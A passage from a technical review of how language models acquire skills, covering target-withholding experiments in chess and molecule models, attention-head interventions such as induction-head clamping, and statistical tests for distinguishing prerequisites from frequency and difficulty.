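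Further runs at 9.7 million parameters show how the two kinds of saving developed. The last column is the figure for the true rule multiplied by the reported ratio between the two rules.

| Tokens read before the targets returned | Cost of the true rule | Approximate cost of the permuted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 77 million | 24% | 38% |
| 145 million | 10.6% | 27% |
| 619 million | 0.79% | 10% |

Both figures are fractions of the tokens needed to learn the true rule from a random start. At the last checkpoint, the model learned the permuted rule with about a tenth of those tokens, although nothing in the games had prepared it for the scrambled labels. General progress can account for that tenfold reduction. The model needed nearly 13 times fewer tokens again to learn the true rule, and this further reduction is specific to replying to check.

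The division is approximate. A model could learn the permuted rule by working out the real reply and then translating it into the new label, so some of the tenfold saving may come from knowledge about check. The model also had a head start on the true rule, since it already gave legal replies 37% of its probability and presumably gave the permuted labels almost none. It got this head start from the rest of the games, but it means the ratio reflects what the model already knew as well as how fast it could learn more.

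Another experiment shows that the new examples build on what a network has already learned. Marosi and Antal calculated how the returned targets had changed a model's weights at one checkpoint, then added the same change to other checkpoints of that run without any training. In models of 64 million parameters, the change from the checkpoint at 226 million tokens raised the probability of legal replies to between 63% and 65% at all checkpoints from 322 million tokens onward, but only from 28% to 37% at 97 million tokens. The change evidently relies on something that the later checkpoints contained and the earlier ones lacked. Adding it to a model from a different random start had no effect, so the change depends on how a particular network stores what it has learned.

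### Which other positions help

Even when they are not in check, players can't move their king to an attacked square or move away a piece that shields it. When Marosi and Antal withheld the targets on boards with these restrictions from models with 9.7 million parameters, corpus support for replying to check fell by 63%. Withholding random sets of 29% and 16% of positions reduced it by 33% and 19%, about as much as expected if all positions contributed equally. So the related boards contributed far more than ordinary ones.

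This is the study's most specific evidence that one kind of practice helps with another, but it comes from two random starts. Both kinds of board also involve the same rule, that a player may not leave the king open to capture, so handling them may be more like two parts of one skill than a component skill and a composite one.

The loss of related practice also matters mainly when the skill's own examples are scarce. Support was about 0.027 in the middle of the range where Marosi and Antal made this comparison, so a 63% cut would leave 0.010. By their formula, that cut would lower the odds of a legal reply by 63% in a model with no check targets, by 13% in one that keeps a tenth of them, and by less than 2% in one that keeps them all. Their analysis allows for a further loss that is the same in all three cases. Removing phrases like "a few days" similarly had little effect on models that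 had seen "a beautiful five days" itself.

Even among replies to check, training on one kind didn't always help with another. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on games without checks and trained it on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% at new knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where every legal reply was a block. Training on 3,072 ordinary moves had the same effect in those positions. Training on blocks raised the probability there to 89%.

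The knight examples did help in positions where a block was one of several legal replies, raising the probability of a legal move from 44% to 58%. Most likely the model had learned to move the king or capture the attacker, since those replies are also legal in many of those positions. Each set of examples had only one training run, but the difference between blocks and other replies is large. A model can therefore practice "replying to check" thousands of times and be no better at blocking. The frequency account fits these results better if examples of each kind of reply are counted separately.

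### Molecules and capital cities

Marosi and Antal found the same pattern with chemical formulas in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. A ring of six carbon atoms is "C1CCCCC1", where the first 1 opens the ring and the second closes it. A model trained without closing digits as targets gave the right digit a probability of 0.04% and usually predicted another atom. Once closing digits were included as targets, the probability reached 36% after two training steps and 60% after twelve.

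Anyone testing this model's checkpoints would have concluded that it had not begun to learn about closing rings. Without a permuted rule for molecules, we can't tell how much of the quick learning was specific to rings. Across chess, text and molecules, Marosi and Antal compared 207 cases in which the withheld targets were returned while a model's score was still near its lowest. The score correctly predicted which of two models would learn the skill with less data in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, while background loss did so in 77%.

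They did use a permuted rule in a test with 7-billion-parameter language models. They withheld the name of a country's capital as a target wherever it appeared within 128 tokens after the country. When they returned these targets to the last checkpoint, the models in two runs reached the chosen level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. The permuted rule matched capitals with the wrong countries. Learning it from the last checkpoint took 12 times as much data as learning the true matches, compared with 1.3 times as much from scratch.

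This saving is also specific, but it may not involve a prerequisite. A model could still train on the whole sentence "Paris is the capital of France", because the capital comes before the country. It may therefore have learned the capitals from the same facts in a different order. That is close to ordinary practice, and a defender of the frequency account could reasonably count it as practice.

### What the frequency account keeps

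General progress made replying to check much easier to learn, but the models still needed direct training on it. Chess models never trained on replies to check gave moves that ignored the check a probability of 46% to 50% at every background loss below 2.2 nats, even as they improved at other positions. When the most advanced 64-million-parameter checkpoint was then trained with those targets restored, the probability fell to 14% within eight steps.

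A few early examples also had a lasting effect. Models that had kept 3% of their check targets, once the other targets were restored, needed only a quarter as much further training as models that had kept none, at equal background loss. The frequency account is therefore right that a skill's own examples matter, but wrong that each example has the same effect at any time, since the same examples taught an advanced model far more than an untrained one.

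### Removing a likely component

Marosi and Antal tested whether chess models need information about which squares are under attack to learn where to move a king in check. They located a part of the models' internal activity that carries this information and influences king moves, then suppressed it in 24 checkpoints while reintroducing the withheld targets. The models needed only 2.9% more data to learn to reply to check than they did with a random part of the same size suppressed.

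Suppressing it removed between 50% and 64% of the influence that attacked squares had on king moves, so the models may have used what remained or got the information another way. Blocking a move doesn't require moving the king, which may also have made the loss matter less. Still, a component that seems obvious from the rules of chess made little difference to how fast the models learned.

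## Blocking or supplying an attention mechanism during training

Marosi and Antal suppressed information about attacked squares in chess models that had already trained for some time. Other researchers have penalized a mechanism or built it in from the first step of training, while leaving the examples unchanged. These mechanisms are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

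For each head, the network computes three lists of numbers at every position, called a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the results into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. Its output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values $v_j$,

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

If an attention head gives 0.9 of its weight to one word, it passes on mostly information about that word. Some heads specialize during training, although nobody assigns them their roles.

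### Heads that follow grammar

BERT, the model that fills in missing words, forms attention heads that give most of their weight to grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another may link "builds" to its object, "nests". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied when these heads form and whether BERT needs them to learn grammar.

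For each grammatical relation, they picked the attention head that tracked it best and measured how often that head gave its highest weight to the correct related word. They tested grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

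In all three of their training runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammar heads formed abruptly as this drop began, and accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply a little later. We would expect this order if grammatical ability depends on the heads, but a comparison of finished models did not support that dependence. Among 25 published BERT models with different random starts, those whose heads tracked grammar more closely did no better on BLiMP. Perhaps all 25 had enough of this structure that more of it made no difference.

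### A penalty on the grammar heads

To test the dependence directly, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $L_{\text{words}}$ is the usual error in predicting missing words, and the sum runs over pairs of words that a parser marked as grammatically linked. The number $\gamma_{ij}$ is the strongest attention that any head gives between the two words, added over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table shows averages over three runs for each kind of training.

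| Grammatical attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the heads throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at 100,000 steps and 13 points at 300,000, and the sharp rise in accuracy did not occur. The standard errors at 300,000 steps are as large as 5 points, so the 13-point figure is uncertain.

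Poor word prediction alone doesn't explain why the suppressed models were bad at grammar. The promoted models had an even higher loss, yet their grammar was as good as that of the ordinary models. They also did worst on GLUE, a set of general language tasks, with an average score of 0.59 at 100,000 steps compared with 0.74 after ordinary training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have affected some closely related structure, which could be what the models really needed.

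They conclude that grammatical ability can't develop without this structure, which seems too strong. The suppressed models still scored well above 50%, so they had learned some grammar without it. The penalty also stayed on until the end, which kept the models from using the heads as well as from learning with their help. Execution dependence is therefore enough to explain the result, because if BERT relies on these heads whenever it judges a sentence, a model without them would do badly even if they had played no part in learning.

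To find learning dependence, researchers need to block a mechanism for only part of training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues mention an image recognition study that found such a case. Early in training, its networks needed neurons that respond to particular classes of image, but the finished networks did not depend on them.

### Lifting the penalty early

The models in the last row of the table had the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. Their grammar heads then formed sooner and tracked grammar more closely than in ordinary training. At 100,000 steps, their loss was slightly but significantly lower than that of the ordinary models, but their scores on BLiMP and GLUE were not significantly different. By 300,000 steps, the difference in loss had disappeared. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, so part of the gain may be due to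 chance.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues explain the gain from holding back the heads by competition. A simple prerequisite account would not predict a gain, since holding back the heads should delay whatever depends on them or at best make no difference. Under the penalty, the loss began to fall quickly at about 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop. These models attended less to the nearest words and seem to have relied more on distant ones. A short period of learning this way may give a model associations that help it later, including when it forms its grammar heads. The grammar heads would then have helping prerequisites of their own, which a model pushed to form the heads from the start would miss. This explanation fits the promoted models, which predicted words better than the ordinary models at first but worse later.

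The gain from brief suppression conflicts with the prerequisite account less than it seems to. Grammar heads normally form at around 20,000 steps, so a penalty that ends at 3,000 hardly deprives the model of them. A better test would block the heads from just before they normally form until some time afterwards.

Longer penalties were harmful. When the penalty lasted well beyond 6,000 steps, the grammar heads formed later and less abruptly, and with long enough penalties there was no sudden change at all. The models that did worst on every measure were those whose penalty was lifted around step 6,000, while they were switching to the other strategy. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also report that grammatical ability always rose after grammatical attention did, even when they changed the point in training at which the attention rose. This is better evidence that the ability depends on the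 attention than the order in ordinary runs, but it doesn't show whether BERT needs the heads to learn grammar or only to use it.

### Copying in two steps

Induction heads are a simpler case because researchers know how they work. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them as attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. For example, if each word is one token and the text reads "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", an induction head raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

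The head depends on another one in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. The two steps are as follows:

1. At each position, the previous-token head attends to the token just before it and copies information about that token. The position of "Lovelace" now also contains the information that "Ada" came before it.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head compares its query with the keys of the earlier positions. The query matches the position that has "Ada" before it, so the head attends to "Lovelace" and copies it into the prediction.

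Without the first step, the query could find the earlier "Ada" but not the word after it, which makes this a clear case of execution dependence. The two heads must be in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot form this circuit. In a two-layer model the pair is enough, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, while larger models use more complex versions of it.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period early on. During the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text. The researchers measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might account for most of it.

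### Supplying the first step

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one. The key at "Lovelace" then partly describes "Ada", without needing a previous-token head to put that information there. With this change, one-layer models showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and larger models showed it earlier than usual.

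This is close to the comparison needed to test the prerequisite account. Only the availability of the first step changed. The training text and the number of chances to practice copying stayed the same, so the frequency account can't explain why the improvement came sooner. A defender of the complexity account could say that the remaining function was simpler, but this again measures complexity relative to what the network already has.

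The experiment shows that the missing step was holding the models back. But it doesn't show that an ordinary model learns to look at the previous token before it learns to copy. Both heads may develop together, each improving as the other does.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by supplying different parts of the circuit in a two-layer transformer. Each sequence contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label. One of the two characters then appeared again, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to find the answer in the sequence itself.

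Guessing among the five possible labels would be right 20% of the time. The models soon reached 50% by choosing between the two labels they had just seen, and stayed there for a long time. Then the loss fell suddenly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues call their method clamping. At every training step, they replaced the output of one part of the network with what a perfect version of that part would produce, and let the rest learn as usual. They divided the circuit into three parts: the first layer's computation, matching the current character with an earlier one, and copying the label into the answer.

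| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous item | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
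| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |

Supplying the whole first layer helped a great deal, but supplying only its attention pattern made little difference because the layer still had to learn to pass on what it attended to. Similarly, with the learned blocks of vectors for editing digits, one skill helped with another only when it was in a form the other could use.

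Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a model in which performance depends on the product of three quantities. In the simplest version these are three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose product should be 1. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

and changes the other two in the same way. If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $c$ is already 1, the rate is about 0.1, and if $b$ and $c$ are both 1, it is 0.9. As with the two parameters in the model by Nam and colleagues, each part grows slowly while the others are small.

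This is learning dependence without a direction, because having any of the parts makes the others learnable sooner and none of them has to come first. A skill can therefore appear late because several of its parts must develop together, even if it doesn't depend on any earlier skill. In that case, a developer has no prerequisite to teach first, unless one of the parts is also useful for something else. Previous-token heads may be such a part in real language models, since they could help join the pieces of a word split into several tokens. A model could then learn this first step of the circuit before the step is useful for copying.

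Researchers can also use clamping to find which part of a skill causes a delay. The sudden drop came later when Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character or more labels. When they trained the parts separately, they found that more characters slowed only matching and more labels slowed only copying. They could not have learned this from the acquisition time of the whole skill.

The experiments also show that blocking a single head can be misleading, because a model may need a mechanism that any of several heads can provide. The second layer had eight heads, and removing any one of them from the finished model lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point. Models trained from the start with only one of the eight heads active still learned the task, whichever head it was, though somewhat later.

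*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities. Only three of them became large during training, and together they formed an induction head. When the researchers removed the other 16, the head formed at the same time or slightly earlier, so it did not depend on them in that task.

### Heads that change function

If induction heads form early, they might in turn be a prerequisite for more abstract skills. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a language model has to answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied heads that represent the task itself, which in this case is naming a country's capital. Researchers call the output of these heads a function vector, because adding it to the model's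 activity makes the model perform the task even without useful examples.

To find these function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that countries no longer matched their capitals. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on correct examples. If this made the right answer more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads had little or no overlap. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly lowered accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads, as long as the main function-vector heads stayed in place. Earlier studies had found a larger effect, partly because some of the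 heads they disabled acted as both types.

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that later carried task information first behaved like induction heads, then gradually stopped. They saw no head change in the other direction.

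They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. They also suggest that some heads may do both jobs, and score lower on the test for induction because they do both. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so a head doesn't have to go through that stage.

These observations show that function-vector heads form after induction heads, but not that they depend on them. Induction heads might come first because they are simpler, or because models get so much practice in copying from ordinary text. A head that already collects information from earlier tokens may then be convenient to reuse, even if the model could have used a different head just as quickly. The lack of function-vector heads turning into induction heads is also weak evidence of dependence, since most induction heads had formed long before any strong function-vector heads existed.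 Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads during training to see how this affects function-vector heads.

### Training without a reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran an experiment close to the one Yin and Steinhardt proposed. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on ordinary text but ignored the prediction error on any token that an induction head could have predicted, rather than blocking the heads directly. For example, if "Ada Lovelace" had occurred earlier in the text, the model's prediction of "Lovelace" after a later "Ada" didn't count towards the training loss. This kind of target thinning, aimed at a mechanism rather than a topic, removed 31.7% of the targets.

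Models trained without the copying targets were much worse at copying. After 5,000 steps, one such model continued a repeated sequence of random tokens 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model that lost the same number of targets at random scored 93.5%, so the amount of training did not cause the difference. The ordinary model had 12 heads that at some point scored above 80% on a test for induction, while the model without copying targets had one.

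These models did about as well as ordinary models on 34 abstract tasks, with an average accuracy of 19.5% compared with 20.6%. They began to improve at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads still formed and still mattered for the tasks. So the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads isn't necessary for these skills, and it doesn't seem to make them develop earlier.

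Şahin and colleagues also tested the models on prompts in which none of the examples had the same answer as the question. The models without copying targets then scored higher (22.1% compared with 15.1%). But this version puts models that copy at a disadvantage, because in a task with only two possible answers, all the examples show the wrong one. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

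Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, and on several of these the models without copying targets were still ahead.

| Task | Ordinary training | Without copying targets |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense of a verb | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Plural of a noun | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Capital of a country | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Spanish to English | 7.0% | 11.7% |

Learning to copy may therefore compete with these skills more than it helps them. This could be the competition for capacity that the Resource model describes, because ignoring the copying targets gives all the other targets a larger share of each update.

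However, the intervention did not completely remove the suspected prerequisite. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at copying random tokens was still about a third of the ordinary model's (a 66% relative drop). A weak or partial induction circuit might be enough to help the model learn more abstract skills. In a stricter version, the researchers also ignored targets that a model could predict from similar tokens, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This reduced copying by 89%, but average accuracy on the abstract tasks also fell, to 10.9%. The stricter version removed over half of all targets, including many that had nothing to do with copying, so we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the model copied less well or because it had fewer targets to learn from.

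### Changing the mechanism or the data

Adding a penalty or clamping part of a network leaves every training example in place, unlike removing sentences or targets. If the model then learns a skill earlier or later, it can't be because the model trained on that skill more or less often.

Researchers can also supply a mechanism, which they can't do by removing data. Supplying a mechanism is often more informative than blocking one, because a model that loses a component may do badly for many reasons, including general damage, but a model given a particular component is unlikely to learn a skill sooner by accident. The altered architecture and the clamping experiments are therefore better evidence of learning dependence than the permanent penalty on BERT's grammar heads.

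These methods work only if researchers know what to block or supply. They can describe copying in enough detail to build part of it into a network, but they can't yet describe most skills that language models learn late, such as translation, as completely. The precise results also come from the smallest models. Singh and colleagues used a two-layer model and an artificial task, and Olsson and colleagues call their evidence causal for small models but only correlational for large ones.

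Among the studies covered here, the largest models in which researchers tested a suspected prerequisite by intervening in training had 2.8 billion parameters. Şahin and colleagues report similar results at that size and at 1 billion, and at both sizes the abstract skills did not depend on strong copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples in their smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and that function-vector heads became more important as models grew. A prerequisite found in a small model may therefore matter less in a larger one, which has other ways to do the same task.

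## How to tell a prerequisite from frequency and difficulty

If skill $A$ is a prerequisite for skill $B$, a model that learns $A$ later should also learn $B$ later, and a model that never learns $A$ may never learn $B$. Some researchers only observed when models learned the two skills, while others changed the training data or the network and checked what happened to $B$. The table compares six study designs for a component skill $A$ and a composite skill $B$, and shows what the simplest version of each explanation predicts.

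| Design | Frequency account | Complexity account | Prerequisite account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in one run | $A$ first, because it is more common | $A$ first, because it is simpler | $A$ first, because $B$ needs it | All three accounts predict the same order |
| Order across models | Same order if the training texts are similar | Same order in all models | $A$ before $B$ in all models | Most training texts share the same common and rare skills |
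| Training on $A$ and $B$ instead of $B$ alone | $B$ needs as many of its own examples as before | Same as for frequency | $B$ needs fewer of its own examples | $A$ may help only because it resembles $B$ |
| Removing the text that teaches $A$ | No effect on $B$ | No effect on $B$ | $B$ later or never | The text also taught other things |
| Withholding the targets for $A$ | No effect on $B$ | No effect on $B$ | $B$ later or never | The model still reads the examples of $A$ |
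| Blocking or supplying a mechanism | No effect on $B$ | No effect on $B$ | $B$ later if blocked, sooner if supplied | The model may need the mechanism to perform $B$, not to learn it |

The phases of word prediction and the checkpoints of open models belong to the first two rows. The parity tasks, the compositions of lookup tables and Skill-It belong to the third, "a beautiful five days" to the fourth, and the attention heads to the last. The chess experiments only partly fit the fifth row, because Marosi and Antal mostly withheld the targets of the skill they were measuring, which tests the frequency account. They also withheld the targets on related boards, which tests whether one kind of practice helps with another.

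In the last four rows, the frequency and complexity accounts make the same prediction, so a delay in $B$ is evidence of dependence. It doesn't show how much of $B$'s usual lateness arises because $B$ is rare or difficult. To find that out, researchers also have to change how common $B$ is.

### A formal test of order

Research on human learners has produced a precise test for the first two designs. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, describe a student's knowledge state as the set of problem types that the student has mastered. Their theory is the basis of ALEKS, an online system that millions of students have used. Let $\mathcal{K}_A$ be all the possible states that include skill $A$, and $\mathcal{K}_B$ all those that include $B$. Then $A$ precedes $B$ if

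$$\mathcal{K}_B \subseteq \mathcal{K}_A,$$

which means that no learner has $B$ without $A$. One student who can do $B$ but not $A$ is enough to refute the claim. For language models, each checkpoint can count as a learner, and its state is the set of skills on which it passes the threshold.

Doignon and Falmagne give an example with ten types of algebra problem. Every student who can graph a line from its equation can also plot a point, so plotting precedes graphing, and this looks like a real prerequisite. But every student who can add integers has also mastered either equivalent fractions or multiplying a decimal by a whole number. Adding integers requires neither skill, so this pattern probably comes from the order in which schools teach the topics. Precedence therefore describes a particular group of learners and their experience, which for a language model comes from the training text.

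ALEKS uses such structures to suggest what a student is ready to learn next, and students succeed at about 93% of those suggestions. A structure can be this useful for teaching even if some of its links come from the curriculum.

Applying this test to a single training run reveals almost nothing about prerequisites. If a model learns 91 skills one after another and forgets none of them, all 4,095 pairs of skills pass, including unrelated ones such as naming the capital of France and doing long division. Adding models helps only if they learn the skills in different orders. The regularity that Liu and colleagues found therefore makes prerequisites harder to identify. If every model had learned the skills in exactly the same order, all 4,095 pairs would still pass.

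The test can only rule out strict prerequisites. If $A$ helps with learning $B$ but isn't required, we should expect some learners to learn $B$ without $A$, but more slowly.

Testing skills in pairs also misses cases where a learner needs any one of several skills. In the algebra example, a student who can graph a line has mastered either the graphing of integer functions or two other topics, multiplying binomials and simplifying quotients with exponents. None of the three precedes graphing a line, since some students manage without it. Doignon and Falmagne handle this by asking about sets. Is a student who fails everything in the set practically certain to fail $B$ too? With $m$ skills there are

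$$m\,(2^{m-1} - 1)$$

such questions, which is 5,110 for ten skills and more than $10^{29}$ for 91. They start with pairs, which experienced teachers can judge, and work out many of the other answers from those already given. For larger sets they use test results. For two skills $A$ and $C$, they estimate how often students who fail both also fail $B$, and accept the link if

$$P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ and } C \text{ fail}) > \theta$$

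for some high threshold $\theta$.

This rule could mislead researchers when applied to a skill that models learn very late. If 99% of checkpoints fail $B$, then about 99% of those that fail $A$ and $C$ will also fail $B$, even if the skills are unrelated. Researchers would also need the failure rate on $B$ among checkpoints that pass $A$ or $C$, and a link is plausible only if that rate is clearly lower.

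### False counterexamples

Test results can be wrong, so a learner can appear to have $B$ without $A$ even if no learner actually does. Doignon and Falmagne distinguish careless errors, where a student fails a problem despite having the skill, from lucky guesses. Heller and Wickelmaier describe a model in which these errors and guesses are independent across problems, given the student's true state.

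Language models sometimes fail a test of a skill they have, and sometimes pass by guessing. If a model must score above 80% to pass, one with a true accuracy of 84% will fail a 100-question test about 17% of the time. Lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions, which is why ALEKS mostly avoids such questions. They are rare when the answer has to match exactly, as it did in the tests Liu and colleagues used.

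Suppose $A$ is a strict prerequisite for $B$. The table uses invented rates of 10% for careless errors and 5% for lucky guesses, with 100 checkpoints in each of the three possible states.

| True state | Chance of failing $A$ | Chance of passing $B$ | Checkpoints that seem to have $B$ without $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 95% | 5% | 4.75 |
| $A$ only | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Both skills | 10% | 90% | 9 |
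| All 300 checkpoints | | | 14.25 |

On average, 100 of the 300 checkpoints pass the test for $B$, and about 14 of those seem to lack $A$. Counterexamples are therefore a reason to reject a prerequisite only if there are more of them than the error rates would produce.

Widely spaced checkpoints make this problem worse. Suppose a model learns $A$ and then $B$ between the same two checkpoints. With the same rate of careless errors and no lucky guesses, there is a 9% chance that the test will detect $B$ at an earlier checkpoint than $A$, which would put the recorded dates at least one full interval apart. If the model had $A$ for three checkpoints before it learned $B$, the test would also have to miss $A$ at all three, and the chance falls to about 1 in 11,000.

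Liu and colleagues found that a composite appeared before at least one of its two components in 22 of 76 cases (29%). By the same calculation, if the models had learned every composite between the same two checkpoints as both its components, careless errors at a rate of 10% would produce this order in about 17% of cases, and a rate of 20% in about 30%. The models probably did not learn all the composites that close to their components, so test errors may explain some of the exceptions but are unlikely to explain them all.

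### Comparing runs that differ by chance

Researchers can also compare repeated runs of the same model. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text may learn $A$ at different times. If $A$ helps with $B$, the run that learns $A$ later should tend to learn $B$ later too.

Token counts would give a misleading answer here, because a run that gets off to a poor start will learn everything late. It is better to record the background loss at which each run learns each skill. Call these values $L_A$ and $L_B$, and their averages over all runs $\bar{L}_A$ and $\bar{L}_B$. One can then fit

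$$L_B - \bar{L}_B = b\,(L_A - \bar{L}_A) + \text{error}.$$

The slope $b$ is 1 if every run learns $B$ after a fixed amount of further progress beyond $A$, and 0 if the timing of $A$ makes no difference to $B$. Noise in the measurements of $L_A$ lowers the estimate, so if half of the measured variation in $L_A$ is noise, a true slope of 1 will look like 0.5.

The simple frequency and complexity accounts both predict a slope of zero, because every run has the same skills at the same frequencies. A clearly positive slope would therefore be evidence against both as complete explanations, which the order of learning can never provide. But the slope could also be positive because both skills depend on a third, because $B$ helps with $A$, or because a run that is still learning $A$ has less capacity left for $B$ (the Domino effect). It helps to check whether $L_A$ predicts $L_B$ better than it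 predicts when the run learns an unrelated skill that models usually learn at about the same time as $B$.

Suitable data are freely available. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs to the existing one for each of five small Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 410 million parameters. This makes 50 runs in total. Each run has 154 checkpoints, and after the first 1,000 steps these are only about 2 billion tokens apart, far closer together than the checkpoints Liu and colleagues used.

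With ten runs of one size, a correlation between $L_A$ and $L_B$ has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Pooling all five sizes, after subtracting each size's average, lowers the threshold to about 0.29. Researchers would also have to choose their pairs of skills in advance, because about 200 of 4,095 pairs of unrelated skills would pass a 5% test by chance.

The main difficulty is that the timing of skills may vary too little between runs for the test to work. Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was highly consistent across random starts. Only two runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. A spike probably disturbs many skills at once, so these two runs could create a correlation between unrelated skills. It would be safer to analyze the data with and without them.

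The models are also too small for many late skills. On four of the harder question sets, all five sizes did no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters because they performed poorly. Only the largest PolyPythias models are therefore likely to be very useful for their composite tasks.

Single facts may be more promising than average scores. On two sets of science questions, van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only about 0.5 from step 10,000 onward, although the runs had similar accuracy. Two runs with the same score can therefore answer different questions correctly. For hundreds of films, one could check whether runs that learn the film's director late also learn the director's birth year late. This would compare facts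 of the same kind, and each film would be a separate test.

The order of the training text also varies between runs, and van der Wal and colleagues published the shuffled text for each one. Researchers could count how many examples of $A$ appeared early in each run and check whether that count predicts when the model learned $B$. For common skills, the counts would differ too little for this test. If a skill comes up 20,000 times in the first few billion tokens, its count will typically vary by less than 1% between runs, while the count for a fact that comes up 25 times will vary by about 20%.

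The 25 published BERT models also had different random starts, but researchers compared their grammar only after training. That comparison could miss an effect on timing, since a run that learned both skills late may have caught up by then.

### Inferring causes from finished models

Some researchers have looked for the structure of abilities in the test scores of finished models, which are far more numerous than published checkpoints. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and Hao (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why models that do well on one task also do well on certain others. They found three abilities, which they call reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Factor analysis shows which tasks have correlated scores, but not whether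 one ability leads to another.

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) also tried to infer causal links, using the scores of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They report a causal order from general problem-solving to following instructions to mathematical reasoning.

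A linear causal model of this kind has two parts:

$$x = Gz, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,z_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x$ is the list of a model's benchmark scores and $z$ is the list of its underlying capabilities. The matrix $G$ gives how much each capability contributes to each score. The number $a_{ij}$ is the effect of capability $j$ on capability $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of capability $i$ that the others don't explain.

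Correlations between scores can't show which of two capabilities affects the other. If the capabilities have a correlation of 0.6, a model in which the first affects the second fits exactly as well as one in which the second affects the first. Any method that infers a direction therefore relies on further assumptions about how the data were generated.

One assumption in this case is that scores are weighted sums of capabilities. That may be reasonable over a narrow range, but accuracy can't go above 100%, and accuracy on a composite task is often closer to the product of its components' accuracies than to a sum.

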